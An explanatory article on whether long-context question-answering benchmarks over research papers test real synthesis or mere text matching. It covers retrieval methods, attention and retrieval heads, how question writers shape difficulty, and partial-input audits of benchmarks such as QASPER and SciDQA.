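# Text matching and synthesis in long-context question answering over academic papers

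## What questions about full papers are meant to test, and what counts as text matching

In long-context question answering, a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) receives a question along with one or more whole documents and has to answer from the documents. Research papers suit the task well because they are long and dense, and a careful reader can often work out things from a paper that its authors never wrote down. Researchers test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model can answer many questions about a paper by finding the passage that looks like the question and repeating it, so a high score may not show that the model can reason over a long text, though people commonly take it as a sign of that.

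### Tokens, context windows and the parts of a benchmark

Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word in English, so 12,000 tokens are roughly 9,000 words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own response. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the much larger body of text the model learned from in training.

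Context windows are now much larger than most academic papers. *PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) collects questions that peer reviewers raised about 208 papers, which average 11,723 tokens. OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-6 Astra lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, 922,000 of them for input, which is enough for 78 papers of that average length. Using all of a paper well may still be difficult even when it fits easily, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows.

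A benchmark over papers consists of the papers, questions, a reference answer to each question, a scoring rule and usually some marked evidence, meaning the passages, tables or figures a reader needs to answer the question. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021), by Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, presented QASPER, a typical example whose question types still shape newer benchmarks such as *ResearchQA* (2026). A common score for answers is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Other benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

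Evidence can be a table, an equation or a figure as well as prose. Of the 13,048 pieces of evidence marked in the benchmark *LitTraceQA* (2026), 43.5% are ordinary text, 16.1% are tables, 14.6% are the sentences around a citation, 13.2% are equations and algorithms, and 12.6% are figures. A model that searches only a paper's paragraphs would miss much of this evidence.

### An invented paper and two questions

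Take an invented paper, 12,000 tokens long, whose authors have built a reranker for a system that answers questions. A reranker takes the passages that a first, cheap search has returned and puts them into a better order. In the abstract, the authors write that the reranker raises accuracy from 71.2 to 75.3 percent. In the method section they mention that they trained the reranker on 40,000 examples. Far back, in an appendix, there is a table with the accuracy of the baseline (the system they compare against) at four sizes of training set:

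| Training examples | Baseline accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69.0 |
| 20,000 | 71.2 |
| 40,000 | 74.6 |
| 80,000 | 75.1 |

Question A: what accuracy does the reranker reach? The answer is 75.3, and it is in the abstract for anyone to copy.

Question B: how much of the gain remains when both systems have equal training data? The answer is 0.7 points, and that number is nowhere in the paper. To get it, a reader first needs the size of the reranker's training set, 40,000, from the method section. That size picks out a row of the appendix table, where the baseline's accuracy is 74.6. The reranker's own accuracy comes from the abstract, and 75.3 minus 74.6 is 0.7. (Equal data at 20,000 examples would be just as fair a comparison, but the paper has no result for a reranker with so little training, so 40,000 is the only size that works.)

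The table also shows that the 71.2 in the abstract is the baseline's accuracy with 20,000 examples, half as many as the reranker had. Of the 4.1-point gain the authors claim, 3.4 points disappear when the baseline gets the same amount of data. No sentence in the paper states this, though anyone deciding whether to adopt the reranker would want to know it.

### How retrieval picks passages

Retrieval is the automatic search for passages relevant to a question. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The software cuts the documents into short passages of, say, 100 tokens each, which would turn the invented paper into 120 passages. It then scores each passage against the question and returns the highest-scoring ones.

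Keyword retrieval scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, usually with a formula named BM25. Every word of the question that occurs in the passage adds this much to the passage's score:

log(N / n) × f / (k × (1 − b + b × L) + f)

Here N is the number of passages, and n is the number that contain the word. f measures how often the word occurs in this passage, on a scale that grows slowly (one occurrence counts as 1, ten as 2). L is the passage's length divided by the average length, and k and b are settings, with k typically between 1.2 and 2 and b typically 0.75. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. A word that occurs in every passage, such as "the", gets log 1, which is zero, so it contributes nothing. The fraction rises as a word occurs more often, but by less each time, and it is smaller for long passages, where a word is more likely to appear anyway.

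Suppose that 12 of the 120 passages contain "reranker" and 30 contain "accuracy". With logarithms to base 10, "reranker" has a weight of 1 and "accuracy" a weight of 0.6. In a passage of average length, with k at 1.2, one occurrence of a word makes the fraction 1/2.2, or 0.45. If the abstract contains each word once, these two words give it a score of 0.73 for question A. A passage with one "accuracy" and no "reranker" scores 0.27, and a passage with neither scores 0. The formula doesn't use the meaning of the question, which isn't needed for question A.

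BM25 fails when the question and the paper use different words for the same thing, which Jurafsky and Martin call the vocabulary mismatch problem. If question A were "How well does the re-ordering module perform?", the abstract might share no useful word with it. Retrieval by meaning avoids this problem by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for pieces of text. The model is trained to give texts with related meanings similar lists. The software computes an embedding for each passage in advance and one for the question when it arrives. It scores each passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A more accurate method feeds the question and a passage into one model together, but running that on every passage takes too much computation, so systems often reserve it for the top results of a search that needs less, as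 the reranker in the invented paper does.

Embeddings catch synonyms, but they still measure resemblance. *HIVE* (2026) reports that even the strongest embedding models fell from 59.0 on ordinary fact-seeking searches to 18.3 on searches where recognizing a relevant text takes reasoning. Scores are out of 100 and are higher when relevant texts appear near the top of the first ten results. Later systems narrowed that gap by expanding the query and having language models rerank the results, which adds some of the reasoning that plain similarity leaves out.

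### Locating, combining and inferring

A language model with the whole paper in its context window does not need to run BM25, but it can still answer by text matching, which means finding the passage that resembles the question, in words or in meaning, and repeating its content. Synthesis means deriving an answer that no single passage contains, by combining or reasoning from several. Text matching is enough for question A, however the question is worded. On question B it predictably gives the wrong answer, 4.1, because it takes the figure from the abstract, the passage most concerned with the reranker's gain.

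Synthesis involves three operations that are easy to confuse: locating the evidence, combining it, and inferring something the paper leaves unstated. Question B requires all three, but other questions about the same paper require only some. The answer to "By how many points does the reranker raise accuracy?" is 4.1, which the paper doesn't state, but the reader can infer it from a single sentence. "On how many examples did the authors train the reranker, and what accuracy did it reach?" draws on two distant sections but requires no inference, so a model that can only match text will get it right by matching twice. This second question arguably meets the literal definition of synthesis, since no one passage has the full answer, and a benchmark designer who only counts pieces of evidence will group it with much harder questions. In PeerQA, 30% of the questions have evidence in places that are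 not adjacent, but this figure doesn't show how many of those questions require more than locating each piece of evidence.

Locating evidence can be hard by itself, and Loong, a benchmark over sets of academic papers, financial reports and legal cases, has a category for it called "spotlight locating". *Realize What Matters* (2026) describes this category as finding evidence in one document among similar decoys. Loong's other categories are comparing values across documents, clustering (grouping or integrating evidence from several sources) and chains of reasoning. A model could do well on the locating questions and badly on all the rest, and a single average would hide the difference.

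Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, illustrate the difference with two questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City. A reader can answer the first, which asks for the city's estimated population, from one easily found snippet. The second asks whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy hit the city, so the reader must find two snippets in different parts of the same article and compare them. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measure how much evidence a question needs, how widely that evidence is scattered and how many dependent steps lead from it to the answer. By their method of counting, question A takes one step and question B takes three.

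There is some evidence that models struggle with these operations even when every single judgement is easy. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) gave models long collections of short texts and asked for statistics about them, such as the most frequent label. Each text was simple to label, and they had removed the items that two screening models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, both got wrong. Most of the models they tested still scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, and had trouble identifying and aggregating the relevant items rather than labelling them. The texts came from classification data and transcripts of a role-playing game, so the result does not apply directly to research papers, but it is a good reason not to assume that combining evidence is trivial once a model has found it.

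### What a score can hide

On a benchmark with 80 questions like A and 20 like B, a model that only matches text, and does so perfectly, scores 80. A model that also solves half of the B questions scores 90. The second model looks only slightly better on a leaderboard, even though the first has shown no ability to synthesise. If next year's model improves from 70 to 80, it may have improved only at finding passages. Someone who then chooses it to check whether the gains in published papers hold up will get an answer of 4.1 points when the correct answer is 0.7.

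Bertsch and colleagues describe the long-context benchmarks of their time as predominantly retrieval tasks, where the answer depends on a small fraction of the tokens and the rest is noise. Goldman and colleagues criticize such benchmarks but acknowledge that people do want to look up facts in long documents. These questions are useful for testing that ability, but it is a mistake to call the resulting score a measure of reasoning.

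A long input doesn't show that a question requires synthesis either. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested selective reading on seven long-input benchmarks, including Loong, by giving models search commands and short excerpts instead of the whole input. Claude Opus 4.5's score changed by between −0.4 and +40.0 percentage points relative to reading everything, depending on the benchmark and settings, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9. The size of an input is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a model has to read. Those benchmarks may still require synthesis, because a model that reads selectively can search three times and then subtract. All the evidence for Question B, for example, could fit in three 100-token passages, 2.5% of the paper. Padding the appendix with another 50,000 tokens would make that evidence harder to find without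 adding a step to the reasoning.

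## Why finding a matching passage is so often enough

Question A about the invented paper is easy for a model that only matches text, because a sentence in the abstract answers it in almost the same words. The way scientists write papers produces many such sentences, and people who write questions about papers tend to pick them. Language models are good at finding repeated wording and copying what comes after it, and in most of their training text, the last few sentences are enough to predict the next word. Researchers have measured each of these tendencies, but it is less clear how much each one adds to a model's score on a benchmark of questions about papers, and the link between the training text and text matching is only plausible.

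### Repetition, terminology and headings in papers

Authors usually state their main result in the abstract, again in the introduction and again at the end. In *On the Composition of Scientific Abstracts*, Atanassova, Bertin and Lariviere (2016) compared the sentences of each abstract with those of the article's body in 85,660 articles from the seven journals of the Public Library of Science (PLOS). Two sentences matched if one contained the other, or if they scored at least 0.6 out of 1 on either of two measures of shared wording. They found that 84% of abstracts had at least one sentence with a match in the body, and a third had more than three. More than 23% of all abstract sentences had a match. The method ignores synonyms, so it misses findings restated in different words, and the true amount of repetition is probably higher. The articles were mostly biomedical, and other fields may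 differ.

The amount of repetition varies by section. In the introductions, 4.24% of sentences matched something in the abstract, compared with 3.24% in the discussions, 2.61% in the results and 0.56% in the methods. A matcher therefore has several chances to answer a question about a headline finding, but perhaps only one for a detail of the method. In the invented paper, the figure of 75.3 would probably appear in four places, and the 40,000 training examples in one. But repetition hurts on question B, because each restatement of the 4.1-point gain shows the model the wrong answer again.

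AI-generated papers may repeat themselves more than human-written ones. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same research problems. It measured the share of sentences in each paper that copy at least half of their text, in runs of eight tokens, from an earlier section. The AI-generated paper had the higher share in about 72% of pairs, with ties counting as half. The human-written papers had all been accepted at leading venues, so some of the difference may come from quality rather than authorship. Still, a benchmark built from very recent papers should contain more repetition than the older figures suggest.

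Technical terms also make matching easier, because keyword retrieval gives the most weight to rare words. Authors tend to keep the same term for a component, since switching from "reranker" to "sorter" would confuse readers, and a coined name such as QASPER has no synonym. A question that contains the term therefore leads almost directly to the few relevant passages. This is inferred from how scientists write rather than measured, but it fits the strong results of keyword search on questions that authors write about their own papers.

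Headings probably help too. Almost 98% of the PLOS articles have an introduction, methods, results and discussion, so a reader who wants the number of training examples knows where to look. But PLOS asks for that structure, and a model with the whole paper in its context window may not need headings to find the answer.

### How question writers make the passage easy to find

*LitSearch* (Ajith, Xia and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known figures on how much wording questions borrow from the papers they target. It is a benchmark of 597 questions that each describe a paper the system has to find. Researchers wrote 246 of the questions about their own recent conference papers, and GPT-4 wrote the other 351, each from a paragraph in which another paper cites the target. On average, 43% of the words in the researchers' questions also occurred in the target paper's title or abstract, compared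 with about 33% for GPT-4's questions. Ajith and colleagues expected this difference because researchers reuse their own terminology and ask about their main findings, which are in the abstract.

Where the overlap is greater, the papers are much easier to find. On the more specific questions, BM25 ranked 62.6% of the target papers in its top five when the papers' authors wrote the question, and 38.5% when GPT-4 wrote it from a citation. The figures for GritLM, the best embedding model in the comparison, were 82.5% and 67.7%. Searching by meaning thus narrows the gap from 24 points to 15, and the remaining gap suggests that authors' questions resemble their abstracts in content as well as vocabulary.

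However, the 0.33 figure is partly the result of filtering, so the gap between it and 0.43 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of who wrote the questions. Many of GPT-4's first questions shared so many words with the target paper's title that BM25 would have found the paper trivially, and LitSearch discarded them. This filter removed 80% of the questions from papers outside the ACL Anthology, a large collection of computational linguistics research. LitSearch also measures overlap with titles and abstracts, not with the passage in a paper that contains an answer.

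Shared words help a matcher find a passage, but it only gets the answer right if the passage states the answer. Question writers also tend to ask questions that a single passage answers. *Bringing legal knowledge to the public by constructing a legal question bank* (2025) compares questions that people and a language model wrote about 100 pages of a legal information site. A single paragraph answered 89.9% of the 2,685 human questions. The paper attributes this to workers reading one paragraph, thinking of questions about it and going on to the next. The model's questions were slightly broader, with 83.2% answerable from one paragraph. Legal guidance isn't research, but annotators hired to write questions about many papers have good reason to work the same way.

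Asking a model for harder questions does not reliably produce them. In *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, Ma, Flor and Wang (2025) gave GPT-4o short encyclopedia passages, with definitions and examples of three types of inference, and asked for multiple-choice questions of each type. Only 42.6% of the 357 questions it wrote were of the requested type. Even with the best prompt, 34.8% were factual or literal. That prompt succeeded least often (24.1%) on questions that connect two explicit statements in a text, the type closest to synthesis. Yet the three expert raters judged 93.8% of all the questions to be good, with a correct answer and clearly wrong alternatives, so a designer who checked only for this kind of quality would have accepted the literal questions. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the passages were a few hundred words long,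 so the percentages may not apply to newer models and full papers.

*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable result for research papers. The study took questions that peer reviewers had asked about submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had models write questions about the same papers. Experts read the papers and judged the questions without knowing their source. One criterion was whether a question took effort. A question failed if it could be answered by quoting the paper, and passed if the answer required connecting sections or seeing an implication that the authors had not stated.

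| Who wrote the questions | Share that took effort | Share of question words found on the paper's first page |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.54 | 28% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.32 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.26 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba) | 0.02 | 55% |

Qwen2.5-32B, by far the weakest of the models, drew heavily on the first page, which contains the abstract. But o3 took fewer words from that page than the human reviewers did and still asked shallower questions, so steering a model away from the abstract will not by itself produce questions that need synthesis. Nearly half of the reviewers' questions did not need synthesis either. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

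A writer who knows the answer can also unintentionally include part of it in the question. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, studied 77,004 web search queries that eight models wrote while playing a person searching for information. In one scenario, a friend is worried about the symptoms of mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. People searched for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", whereas a model used "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", a term the searcher would only learn from the results. Such terms made up 7.4% of the meaningful concepts in the queries and appeared in 97 of the 100 scenarios. No prompt eliminated them, not even one that told the models to avoid them, but selecting among finished queries removed 99%. Human checkers confirmed only about two-thirds of the suspect terms, so the true rate is probably below 7.4%. Someone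 who writes a question with the paper open is at least as prone to this, and keyword retrieval can use a leaked term to find the matching passage.

Similarity between a question and its source helps a reader who can search the source while answering, as a model with the paper in its context window can. It does not make the question easier for everyone. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) describes an operating-systems course with 25 participants, in which questions written with ChatGPT's help were closer to the textbook than the instructor's own, but students did worse on them. The instructor's questions may have been more familiar because students were used to how the instructor taught and phrased things.

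### How a model finds a passage and copies from it

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and earlier text influences each new token through attention, which works like a small search through the whole input. Many small units called attention heads carry out this search. At each step, a head computes a list of numbers, the query, from the current position and compares it with another list, the key, for every token so far, including every token of the paper. It scores each query and key the same way that retrieval by meaning scores the embeddings of a question and a passage, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to blend a third list from each token, the value, and adds the result to the model's running computation, which makes some next tokens more likely.

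Some attention heads, called induction heads, specialise in copying. They give most of their weight to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current text. Suppose the model has begun its answer to question A with "The reranker reaches an accuracy of", and the paper's conclusion contains the same phrase followed by 75.3. An induction head then makes 75.3 the likely continuation. Once the model has written 75.3, the match is longer, and "percent" follows in the same way, so the model can complete the sentence without working out what the reranker did.

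Longer matches attract more attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in a seven-billion-parameter model, attention heads give a token over twice as much attention when the two tokens before it match the current text as when only one does, and even more when three match. A question that repeats a whole phrase from the paper is therefore a much stronger cue than one that shares a single word.

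Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, showed that models depend on a small number of attention heads to copy from long inputs. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only it could answer. A head got credit for each needle token that the model wrote while the head gave its highest weight to that same token in the text. The head's retrieval score was the share of the needle it copied in this way, averaged over about 600 tests per model. Only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and Wu and colleagues called these retrieval heads.

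Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while disabling 50 random heads did much less harm. The models still wrote fluent sentences, but one recommended the beach when the needle said the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. F1 scores on questions about recent news articles also fell, by as much as 23.1%. GPT-4 had written each of those questions from a single extracted paragraph, so one passage was enough to answer it.

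Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, that the set of copying heads changes from one token to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads copy at any given step, but 238 do so at some point. For each token, Lin and colleagues ran the model once to see which heads were copying, then switched those heads off and ran it again. This hurt retrieval far more than disabling the same number of heads from a fixed list.

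Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out that the older method can only detect literal copying. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a passage and push the model towards "Yuki", the name of the person whom the passage connects with it. They therefore scored each head by what it adds to the correct answer. For one token of the input, this contribution is

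a × (u · w)

where a is the weight that the head gives to the token, w is the list of numbers it passes on from that token, and u is the list that stands for the correct answer in the model's output. A head with a large a adds nothing if w has nothing to do with the answer. Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions avoid the needle's wording. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 there. With the 50 highest-scoring heads disabled it scored 0.000, but disabling 50 heads chosen by the copying score left it at 0.292. The model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from its training.

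So models can do more than copy, and they can still find a passage by its meaning when a reworded question no longer matches it literally.

Retrieval by meaning has a bias that can make matching look better than it is. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight embedding models on simple factual sentences. All eight tended to favour the passage containing the answer they already associated with the query, even when that passage was about a different relation. If the same holds for papers, a search will find an unsurprising result more easily than a surprising one, regardless of the question.

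### How little context most text requires

Models acquire these abilities largely by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text, most of which requires little integration. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the preceding text a model needs. For stories, news, Wikipedia articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, it sampled 100 positions from each of 100 documents per type. At each position, a model received only the last 32 tokens, then gradually more, until its top prediction was the actual next token and led the runner-up by at least 0.2 in probability. In 75 to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. Ninety-six tokens is about 70 words, roughly the length of the passages into which retrieval software cuts a paper.

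The result holds for three models with seven or eight billion parameters, but it depends on how sufficient context is defined. Vakilian and colleagues counted only positions where the model, given the full text, predicted the next token correctly and with confidence, which leaves out many hard cases. When they instead measured how much context it takes to reproduce the model's whole range of predictions, short context was sufficient less often. Under a strict threshold, some positions needed nearly the entire text.

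They argue that a model trained on such text acquires a bias towards continuations that fit the last few words. When they detected the positions that depend on distant text and raised the probability of the tokens that the distant text makes more likely, the models answered questions about documents better. This is decent evidence for the bias but weaker evidence about text matching, since copying a number from an abstract 10,000 tokens back also uses distant context. The skew in the training text might explain why models get little practice at combining several distant passages, compared with continuing from one they have found. Even that is uncertain for current models, because developers train them further on tasks that reward long chains of reasoning.

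### Locating text is part of reading

One could reply that finding the right passage is a real reading skill and a legitimate thing to test. Reading tests for people routinely include it. In their study of school reading tests, Ma and colleagues classified 192 expert-written questions and found literal questions alongside the 51% that required connecting information in the text. Question B also depends on this skill, because a reader must find the appendix table to get the numbers to subtract.

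Experiments on attention heads support the reply. Wu and colleagues found that disabling retrieval heads made little difference when a model answered from memory, but did serious harm when it wrote out its reasoning, because it had to keep referring back to the input. Disabling the heads that Gema and colleagues identified reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, from 0.55 to 0.08. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the heads that respond most to the question to pick out the relevant parts of a long input. On two multi-hop tasks, models given only those parts did over 10% better than models given the whole input.

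These results show that synthesis depends on locating, but not that a model which locates well can also synthesise. Ma and Okazaki (2026) give some reason to doubt that it can in *From Interpretability to Performance*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its normal answers over those it gave with its retrieval heads disabled. Its average score at 128,000 tokens on HELMET, a collection of long-input tests, rose from 46.40 to 48.68. When they disabled random heads instead, training still raised the average to 47.04, so perhaps 1.6 points of the gain are due to the retrieval heads in particular. The score for ordering passages by relevance rose by about 4.4 points, but the score for answering questions about long documents rose by only 1.2.

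Lookup questions therefore belong in a benchmark over papers, provided they are scored separately. They also help explain failures on harder questions. If a model gets question B wrong, a designer can ask it separately for the size of the reranker's training set, the baseline's accuracy at that size and the reranker's accuracy. A model that gets all three right but still answers 4.1 to question B has failed at something other than finding the text.

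## Checking how much of a benchmark can be answered without reading the papers

To score lookup questions separately, a designer has to know which questions they are. Withholding part of the input is a better way to identify them than relying on the writers' intentions, because people and models often write a lookup question when they mean to write a harder one. If a model reliably answers a question given only the abstract, that question doesn't require the rest of the paper. The audit described here starts with a word comparison that requires no model, then runs the benchmark several times, usually with more of the paper each time.

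### Comparing answers with single paragraphs

One way to check is to calculate, for each reference answer, the share of its words that occur in each paragraph of the paper, and keep the highest share. Suppose the reference answer to question A is "The reranker reaches an accuracy of 75.3 percent". The abstract probably contains all eight words except "reaches", so the share would be 7/8, or about 88%. A full answer to question B would take its words from three sections and include a number, 0.7, that is in none of them, so its highest share should be much lower.

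Singh, Sarkar and Cohan (2024) used this test on their benchmark, SciDQA, which has 2,937 questions about machine-learning papers. The questions come from peer reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences, and the answers come from the authors' public replies. A language model extracted 26,085 question-answer pairs from these discussions. Two annotators went through 7,000 of them and threw out more than half, including requests for edits and questions of taste. They rewrote the remaining pairs in the third person and added any context needed to understand the question on its own.

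Singh and colleagues also closed off two shortcuts. First, reviewers often refer to a cited work by the paper's own citation marker, so a model could search the paper for the marker and copy the sentence around it. The annotators replaced these markers with placeholders and listed the references at the end of the question and the answer. Second, authors often add a sentence at a reviewer's request, and in the final version that sentence may state the answer outright. SciDQA therefore records whether each question belongs with the initial or the final manuscript, using the initial one unless the authors' reply mentions an addition.

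In the overlap test, 25% of SciDQA's answers shared more than 80% of their words with a paragraph of the paper. For QASA, an older dataset of questions that AI practitioners and authors wrote about papers, the figure was 52%. Copying text from the paper would therefore earn most of the credit on about half of QASA's questions and a quarter of SciDQA's.

That comparison probably makes SciDQA look better than it is. Its answers average about 105 words, compared with 45 for QASA, and a single paragraph is less likely to contain 80% of a longer answer. Paper authors also wrote SciDQA's answers as replies to a reviewer, using new wording even when the paper already said the same thing. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that a question needs synthesis. An answer such as "We used 40,000 examples, as this was all the data we could license" might share few words with the method section, even though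 the question only requires a lookup.

High overlap can also be partly accidental. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) studied ELI5, a set of everyday Reddit questions with paragraph-long answers. On average, 54% of the words in the human answers also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved for the question, but 40% occurred in paragraphs chosen at random. Counting only nouns, names and numbers that were not in the question, the figures fell to 29% and 15%. An audit of papers should include the same control, using random paragraphs from the same paper, and count only content words. The test is useless for very short answers, because finding "yes" in a paper is uninformative and an answer of 0.7 might match an unrelated number, such as a learning rate. About 40% of the answers in QASPER have fewer than five words.

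### Running the benchmark on part of its input

The partial-input tests avoid these problems because they look at whether a model gets the answer right, whatever its wording. Here is what to expect for the two questions about the invented paper:

| What the model receives | Question A (75.3) | Question B (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | wrong, unless it remembers the paper or guesses | wrong, unless it remembers or guesses |
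| Title and abstract | right | wrong, probably 4.1 |
| Top three passages from keyword retrieval | right | probably wrong |
| Marked evidence only | right | right if it can work out the answer |
| Full text | right | right if it can also find the evidence |

A model that scores above chance when given only the question is using memory, general knowledge or hints in the wording. The gain from adding the abstract comes from questions about the main findings. The further gain from adding retrieved passages comes mostly from details that share words with the question, which a search can find. If scores rise a lot more when the marked evidence is added, the search missed important evidence. A model that does much better with the marked evidence than with the full text has trouble finding the evidence. If it fails even with the marked evidence, it has trouble reasoning from it, unless the reference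 answer or the scoring is wrong.

These differences are easy to misread from overall averages when a benchmark mixes several kinds of answer. Dasigi and colleagues ran most of their tests on QASPER with LED-base, a small model of the time that they trained separately on each kind of input. It scored an F1 of 22.5 with the question alone, 22.3 with the abstract, 24.1 with the introduction and 32.8 with the full text. The question-only score is more than two-thirds of the full-text score, but nearly all of it came from yes/no questions (F1 of 66.4) and questions that the paper doesn't answer (66.7), where a model can do well by learning the most common reply. On answers copied word for word from the paper, LED-base scored 5.9 with the question alone and 31.0 with the full text.

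For multiple-choice questions, accuracy without the documents can be compared with chance. In *LongBench v2* (2024), a multiple-choice benchmark with long inputs of many kinds, most models scored between 25 and 30% without the documents, about the same as guessing. The result is less reassuring in *LongSocialBench* (2026), which has questions about online discussion threads. Averaged over 18 models, accuracy was 31.5% with only the answer options, 38.0% with only the question and 43.9% with the normal input. The discussion thread therefore seems to add only about six points, although the comparison is rough because the options-only and question-only tests used subsets of the questions. According to the benchmark's documentation, the results show that the wording of the question is not enough to answer it.

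Some designers use the question-only test as a filter. For *LitTraceQA*, three models, one each from the GPT, Claude and Gemma families, tried to answer the questions without the papers. All three failed on 61.9% of the 4,978 questions in the final collection, and exactly one succeeded on the other 38.1%. A single success on a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that it can be answered without the papers, because three models guessing independently among four options would produce exactly one right answer 42% of the time. The filter also doesn't remove questions that can be answered by text matching. One of the sample questions asks for the headline gains that three papers report, and the marked evidence includes result sentences from their abstracts. No model could answer this question without the papers, but a model that has them needs only three lookups.

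### GPT-4o's scores on SciDQA

Singh and colleagues tested 19 models on the question alone, on the title and abstract, on the three passages that BM25 ranked highest, and on the full text. They had marked the evidence for only part of the dataset and did not run that test. These are the results for GPT-4o, one of the two best models in the comparison:

| What GPT-4o received | Average of six measures | Average of the three LLM judges |
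|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.5 | 63.4 |
| Title and abstract | 50.6 | 66.1 |
| Top three BM25 passages | 46.6 | 53.1 |
| Full text | 54.0 | 66.8 |

The first column averages the grades of three LLM judges, one of which was GPT-4o itself, with three measures of similarity to the reference answer: ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BLEURT and BERTScore, which use language models to compare texts. The judges rated relevance, accuracy, completeness and conciseness, so a short, relevant answer could still get a decent grade if it was wrong. None of these figures is a percentage of questions answered correctly.

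Giving GPT-4o the full text rather than only the abstract raised its score by 3.4 points, and about nine-tenths of that gain came from the three similarity measures. ROUGE alone rose from 11.7 to 26.2, while the judges' score barely changed, from 66.1 to 66.8. GPT-4o apparently used the paper mainly to phrase its answers more like the authors did, as one would expect from text matching. Alternatively, the answers may have become more accurate and the judges may have been too lenient to notice.

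The judges scored GPT-4o's answers ten points lower with retrieved passages than with no paper at all. BM25 probably often returned the wrong passages, and GPT-4o relied on them when it would have done better to use what it knew, so the drop doesn't show that the questions need synthesis. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reports that BM25 ranked a paragraph marked as evidence first for only 22.7% of 4,303 answerable QASPER questions, and that 43% of these questions had more than one marked paragraph. A low score with retrieved passages could therefore mean that the answer is spread over several places, or that it is in one place but worded differently from the question. Checking whether the retrieved passages include the marked evidence, and looking separately at the questions where they do, would help tell these apart.

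A system that retrieves passages can also score well while making little use of them. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the passages their system had retrieved with random ones, its ROUGE score only fell from 24.4 to 24.2, and human raters had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. Yet the system had topped the public leaderboard. At least 81% of the questions in ELI5's validation set, which is held out from training to test systems, had a paraphrase among the training questions, so the system could rely on what it had learned in training instead of the passages. Adding a run with random passages to the audit takes little extra effort.

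The smaller models' scores on SciDQA need more caution. Many of their question-only results list BLEURT and BERTScore values below 1, but the same models score in the tens when given the paper. This looks like a mix-up between a 0-to-1 scale and a 0-to-100 scale. If so, the mix-up lowers those question-only averages by roughly 12 to 17 points and makes having the paper seem far more useful than it was. The largest gain that Singh and colleagues report, 25 points for Vicuna 7B, would shrink by almost half. GPT-4o's results don't have this problem.

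All these models are from 2024 or earlier. A current model may make much better use of a full paper, but it may also have memorized more of the papers in SciDQA, so anyone using the benchmark today should repeat the tests.

### Telling memory from matching

SciDQA's papers date from 2018 to 2022, and the reviews and replies are public, so GPT-4o's training data may include them. That might explain some of its score of 48.5 without the paper. General knowledge might explain the rest, since a specialist can often guess why a team chose one method over another.

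Memory and text matching need different remedies. Using newer papers doesn't prevent text matching, which works just as well on them. Removing a paper's terms from a question may not stop a model that remembers the paper from recalling the answer without the text. Rewriting does make it harder to recall a question and its answer word for word, so Singh and colleagues consider that kind of contamination less likely, though they accept that training on the raw reviews could still help. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which also draws on reviews and authors' replies, combines rewriting with a split by date, using only papers from 2024 for its test questions. The date split protects the test only from models whose training data ends before those papers appeared.

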